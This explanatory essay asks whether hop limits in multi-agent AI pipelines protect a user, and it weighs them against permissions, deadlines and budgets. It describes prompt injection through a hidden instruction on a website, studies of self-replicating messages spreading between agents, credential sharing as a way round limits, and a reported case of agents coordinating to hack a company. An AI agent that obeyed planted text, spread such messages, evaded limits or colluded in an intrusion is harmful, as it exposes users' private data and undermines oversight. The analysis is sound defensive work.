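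The deepest agent is eight hops from Alice: one to her assistant, one to the hotel agent, one to the travel company's agent and five below that. Her program counts one layer and the travel company's counts five, and both are within their limits. Unlike an IP packet, the A2A request has no standard field for counting hops, so the travel company's program can't determine how many agents came before its own agent.

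A credential limit could catch this chain if every agent had to get its own token from the bank's authorization server. With a maximum depth of 5 and one exchange per agent, Alice's two agents and the travel company's agent would use three layers, so only the first two layers of the company's subagents could get tokens. But if the company's agent keeps its token and makes payments at its subagents' request, the bank's server can count only three agents, however many are giving instructions.

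## What would a hop limit stop in an AI agent pipeline, and what would it miss?

Suppose Alice asks an AI service to compare home insurance policies. An orchestrator, the agent that plans and assigns the work, reads her email to find her current policy. It starts a research agent to compare insurers, and the research agent starts a browsing agent to open their websites. Alice has prohibited all agents from contacting an insurer or giving out her address.

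The orchestrator is one hop from Alice, the research agent two and the browsing agent three. If Alice sets a limit of two hops, the browsing agent can't receive any of her authority. Suppose the limit is well enforced, so the program refuses to start agents beyond hop two and services refuse credentials from them. The builders can still have the research agent open the websites itself, or have the orchestrator start the browsing agent directly, which puts both subagents at hop two.

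### Runaway subagents

A hop limit works best against recursion. Suppose an agent can't load an insurer's page and has been told to get help when it is stuck. It starts a helper with the same instruction, the helper fails on the same page and starts another, and so on. Each agent has started only one helper, so none has done anything unusual. Any hop limit ends this chain, and for this purpose it hardly matters whether the limit is two or ten.

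The same fault can also add agents without adding depth. If the orchestrator starts a new research agent after every failure, it may start 500 of them, all at hop two. A hop limit allows this, which is probably why some products with a nesting setting also cap the number of subagents running at once.

### Parties that Alice never considered

The limit stops the research agent from delegating further, but Alice didn't choose that agent. The orchestrator could use an online directory to find one run by a comparison website she has never heard of, and that agent would hold her authority at hop two without exceeding the limit. Only a one-hop limit guarantees that she knows every holder in advance. A list of approved recipients, like the ones on Kerberos accounts, would let her keep a research agent and exclude agents run by strangers.

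An outside agent also exposes her to problems that arise around it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an error or compromise in one organisation's agent can spread into another organisation's network by a route the second organisation can't see or control.

### A subagent misled by what it reads

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text that an AI agent mistakes for instructions. Suppose an insurer's website contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's current policy to a certain address. In the original pipeline, the browsing agent reads this text. If that agent can only fetch web pages and has never seen the policy, it has nothing to send.

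Under the two-hop limit, the research agent may read the page itself, and it probably also has the policy, because it needs something to compare the page with. In that case, the limit has brought the hostile text closer to Alice's private data. Having the orchestrator start the browsing agent avoids this, but the browsing agent then reports directly to the orchestrator, which can read Alice's email. A hop limit restricts only the authority passed down the chain, so it doesn't stop hostile text from being passed up in a report.

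In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested messages that persuade each agent to pass them on. They had a language model rewrite the messages repeatedly and kept the versions that spread best. In their first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one started with the message. In one layout, this agent could write to all the others. In the other, it could write to only one agent, which could write to the rest, so the message needed two hops to reach most of the team. It spread much less in the second layout, but the researchers had developed the messages in the first.

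They then developed messages specifically for chains. Pairs of agents met briefly, and each agent carried only its saved files from one meeting to the next. The team followed some chains for up to ten hops. For messages that ordered an action, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, the infection rate fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The successful messages included an instruction to copy them word for word.

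An agent that had saved such a message in its standing instructions infected its next partner 55% of the time. At that rate, the number of agents each one meets matters far more than the depth of the chain. If each agent meets only one other, the message would get through five hops about 5% of the time. If each meets ten others, each infected agent infects five or six more, and the number of infected agents grows at every hop. Papadopoulos and colleagues put the threshold for spread at 1/*p* contacts per agent, where *p* is the chance of infection per meeting, so here about two are enough.

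A hop limit wouldn't have applied in these experiments because the agents were talking to each other, not delegating. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to each agent's instructions stopped the spread almost entirely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the messages on even without the warning, and the method failed to produce a message that spread on a simulated social network for agents.

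Some influences fade without any defence. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how strongly an evaluator, an agent that judges other agents' work, transmits its preferences along a chain of three hops. On average, only about 1.3% of the effect remained at the end, so a hop limit would add little in that case.

### Instructions lost on the way

Alice's prohibition has to reach whichever agent opens the websites. If it has a 0.95 chance of surviving each hop, independently of the others, it survives *k* hops with probability 0.95^*k*. The last column shows the probability that ten such constraints all survive.

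| Hops | One constraint survives | All ten survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.006 |

If each hop has a 5% chance of losing a prohibition, cutting the pipeline from three hops to two raises the chance that the prohibition survives from 86% to 90%. Keeping all three hops and reducing the loss at each to 1% would raise it to 97%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula with a 3% loss per hop and gets a total loss of 14.1% after five hops and 26.3% after ten. These rates are assumed, and real ones vary a great deal.

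Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, measured how much information is lost in plain relaying. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due. Six agents in turn rewrote the brief, each seeing only the previous version, and a separate model then answered twelve questions from the final version. With a strong model as the relay, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six hops in every message format, a loss of under 0.5% per hop. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82%, a loss of roughly 3% to 8% per hop. The 5% in the table is therefore realistic for a weak relay but far too high for a strong one that only has to copy.

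Zeng also replaced a name in some of the small model's messages with a wrong one. The wrong name survived three more hops in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Later agents had no way to know the right name, so adding agents didn't correct the mistake.

Agents in a real pipeline select, interpret and act as well as copy, and losses can then be much larger. Zeng cites a delegation study by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. According to its title, *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) found that pipelines lose up to 40 accuracy points at the interfaces between stages.

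*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) examines where such losses come from, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything, or eight agents played it once each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent had gained from experience.

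Liu then changed one thing at a time. New agents that received the complete record of earlier games did about as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not in itself hurt performance. In another test, the note's writer could consult the complete record but still had to keep the note to 300 characters. The two strongest models then recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the ten games where they had lost most. The loss came mainly from each agent summarising the previous summary.

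Alice's pipeline can avoid much of this if every subagent receives her original wording along with its own instructions. The prohibition then doesn't depend on a summary at any depth. This reduces privacy, because every subagent sees the whole request, including parts it doesn't need.

A hop limit also doesn't count handoffs between agents that the orchestrator starts one after another. If it starts eight research agents this way, and each continues from the last one's notes, they are all at hop two. Liu's whole chain would fit under Alice's limit even though its notes were rewritten repeatedly.

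Keeping the work in one agent also has a drawback. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents still followed their instructions at six points between the 5th and 25th turns of a conversation. Agents became less likely to obey prohibitions but kept following instructions to do something. If the limit makes the research agent do the browsing as well, its conversation gets longer, and Alice's instruction is a prohibition.

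### Wide pipelines and ordinary messages

A limit of two hops allows one orchestrator to start any number of subagents, and the earlier arithmetic showed how quickly fan-out outweighs depth. Experiments also suggest that the shape of the network matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several, across 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and the system merely combined their results, and by a factor of 4.4 when a central coordinator checked the results. A hop limit wouldn't distinguish well between these two arrangements, since neither needs a long chain.

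*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how errors spread between agents. At each step, an agent with an error passes it to each connected agent at rate *β* and recovers at rate *δ*. Errors grow at first if *β* × *ρ* is greater than *δ*, where *ρ* (the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections) measures how connected the network is. If influence runs both ways along every connection, *ρ* stays below 2 for a line of agents of any length and equals the square root of *n* for a hub connected to *n* others.

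Suppose *β* is 0.2 and *δ* is 0.5. In a line, *β* × *ρ* is at most 0.4, which is below *δ*, so errors fade whether the line has three agents or thirty. With a hub and nine subagents, it is 0.6, so errors grow. In this model, shortening a long line makes little difference, but limiting the number of subagents around a hub can stop the growth. In the paper's experiments, errors also quickly reached most agents in networks with a hub or many connections.

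Agents can also share work without delegating anything. The research agent could message a browsing agent that already works for somebody else and ask it for three prices. The research agent starts no new agent and passes on no credential, so there is no hop to count. This is harmless if the message contains only the names of the insurers, but the research agent might include Alice's address. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 by coordinating on a shared message board, not down a delegation chain.

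### What nobody has measured here

None of these experiments varied delegation depth alone. Zeng comes closest, because the briefs stayed the same from hop to hop, but the agents never carried out the tasks in them. In one variant, each agent first had to say which part of the brief was most urgent and why, but this made little difference to how many facts the strong model kept. In Liu's chains, experience accumulated as the chains got longer. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied conversations between equals, and Kim and colleagues varied the form of coordination and the model.

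Alice therefore can't tell from these results whether a limit of two is safer than a limit of three. A direct test would run the same tasks through pipelines with one to six layers, keep the total number of agents and the spending equal, and include the same hostile web pages and prohibitions in each. It would also have to record whether the agents finished the work, since they could avoid breaking rules by doing nothing.

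### Should builders set one anyway?

An explicit hop limit reliably ends recursive delegation, because the check compares two numbers and does not depend on a model's judgement, which may be wrong. It also keeps down the number of agents whose actions someone has to explain afterwards.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, raises the same concern about responsibility but doesn't propose a maximum number of hops. It warns that in a long chain each agent may pass on a request without examining it, and that users can't reasonably be expected to audit distant subagents. It instead proposes a "liability firebreak", a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything done below it or stop and ask the human for new authority.

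If Alice's pipeline had a firebreak at hop two, the research agent could start the browsing agent only after its operator accepted liability or Alice agreed. An AI agent can't pay compensation, so in practice a company would have to accept liability for it. A hop limit that required Alice's approval to go further would work in nearly the same way. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, but they also warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking.

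The case against a limit is that some useful tasks need many layers of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a subtask further whenever its result is too hard to check, and each split can add a layer. A low limit would stop the splitting while the pieces were still too large to verify.

There is also evidence that handing work to a fresh agent can help. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) compare the errors an agent makes as its context fills up with the information lost in each handoff. In their illustrative example, a fresh agent fails about 1% of steps, while an agent working alone fails 5% by the 22nd step and 19% by the 100th. A handoff is worthwhile once the errors it avoids outweigh the information it loses.

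They tested this on one model reconciling a ledger, with a new agent taking over from its predecessor's summary every five steps. From separate measurements of the two costs, they predicted that the split system would start to do better at about 10 steps. It did better at all three lengths they tried: 20, 50 and 100 steps. They call the number of steps the task's depth, which is different from the depth of delegation. At 100 steps, the work passed through 20 agents.

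If each of those agents appointed its successor, a two-hop limit would stop the job after ten steps. If an orchestrator started all 20 in turn, the same work would stay within the limit, with the same number of summaries. The limit wouldn't necessarily prevent long tasks, but it would push builders towards a central orchestrator that holds broad authority throughout.

Builders who find that too much trouble may share credentials, much as SPKI's designers feared people would lend their keys. The research agent could give the browsing agent its own token, including access to Alice's policy, and services would still see one agent at hop two. Tomašev and colleagues warn against passing raw access keys to subagents for the same reason. A hop limit's effect on safety may depend mostly on what happens when an agent reaches it. If the agent can easily ask for another hop, Alice can approve or refuse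 it, but if the agent can only fail, the obvious workaround is to share the token.

### Choosing a number

A company could start by recording how deep its useful chains go, under a limit high enough to catch only loops. It has to count in the same units as the final limit, since layers of agents and layers of tokens can differ. Suppose it records 1,000 useful tasks, and 30% of the chains that reach any given hop continue to the next:

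| Limit | Useful tasks that need more hops |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 |
| 2 | 90 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 |

If the company already has a limit of three, its records contain no fourth hop, even if some tasks needed one. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) handles the same problem in measuring how far malicious messages spread between agents. It treats a chain as cut off, not finished, if the run ends soon after the chain reaches its deepest hop. It also fits a constant probability that a chain continues from one hop to the next. The company could do the same with its first three hops and estimate that about 27 tasks needed a fourth.

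Such records show how many tasks each limit would leave unfinished, but not what losses it would prevent. Suppose each completed task is worth €5, and each additional layer adds an expected loss of €2 per task that uses it. Raising the limit from two to three lets 90 tasks use a third layer, and 63 of them finish there, so the company gains €315 and loses €180. Raising it from three to four gains €95 and loses €54. The ratio of gain to loss hardly changes, so every further increase would also pay. If the expected loss were €4 per task, no increase would pay.

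If the risks are constant, the calculation favours either a single hop or no limit. A limit in between makes sense only if each further layer is more dangerous than the last, or if deep tasks are worth less. Lost instructions could make later layers more dangerous, because the chance of breaking Alice's prohibition rises with each hop, but the company would have to measure its own pipeline to find out by how much.

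Until somebody makes that measurement, a sensible choice is the lowest number that allows nearly all known useful tasks, with a way to request more hops. The limit can also vary with the action. Alice's agents might fetch public web pages at hop four, read her email only at hop one, and never send anything without asking her.

### Narrower permissions, deadlines and budgets

Permissions protect Alice better than a hop limit against a misled subagent. If the browsing agent can fetch public pages but has no access to her policy, a hostile page can't trick it into revealing the policy, at any depth in the chain. Permissions can also enforce some instructions. If none of the subagents has a tool for submitting forms or sending email, a subagent that never receives the instruction not to contact insurers still has no direct way to do so. Tomašev and colleagues recommend restricting operations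 as well as tools, for example to reading certain rows of a database, and granting sensitive access only while a task needs it. But no permission can guarantee an honest comparison, and a false price on a website would still reach Alice's report.

A short lifetime limits how long anyone can misuse a stolen credential and how many hops a slow chain can reach. If Alice's authority expires after ten minutes and each agent takes 30 seconds to start the next, a chain can't grow beyond 20 hops. But if every agent starts two others, the twentieth hop alone could contain more than 500,000 agents, so a deadline can't replace a limit on fan-out.

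A spending budget limits both the depth and the width of delegation. If Alice allows €5 and each agent costs €0.20, the service can start at most 25 agents, whether they form a chain or all report to the orchestrator. This works only if all agents draw on the same running total. If each one receives its own €5, the total allowance grows with the number of agents.

For purchases, Tomašev and colleagues point to AP2, a payment protocol in which a user signs a mandate that lets an agent spend up to a stated amount. The mandate caps the financial loss, but it does little to prevent harmful actions that cost almost nothing. For example, a single agent at hop one can email Alice's policy to a stranger.
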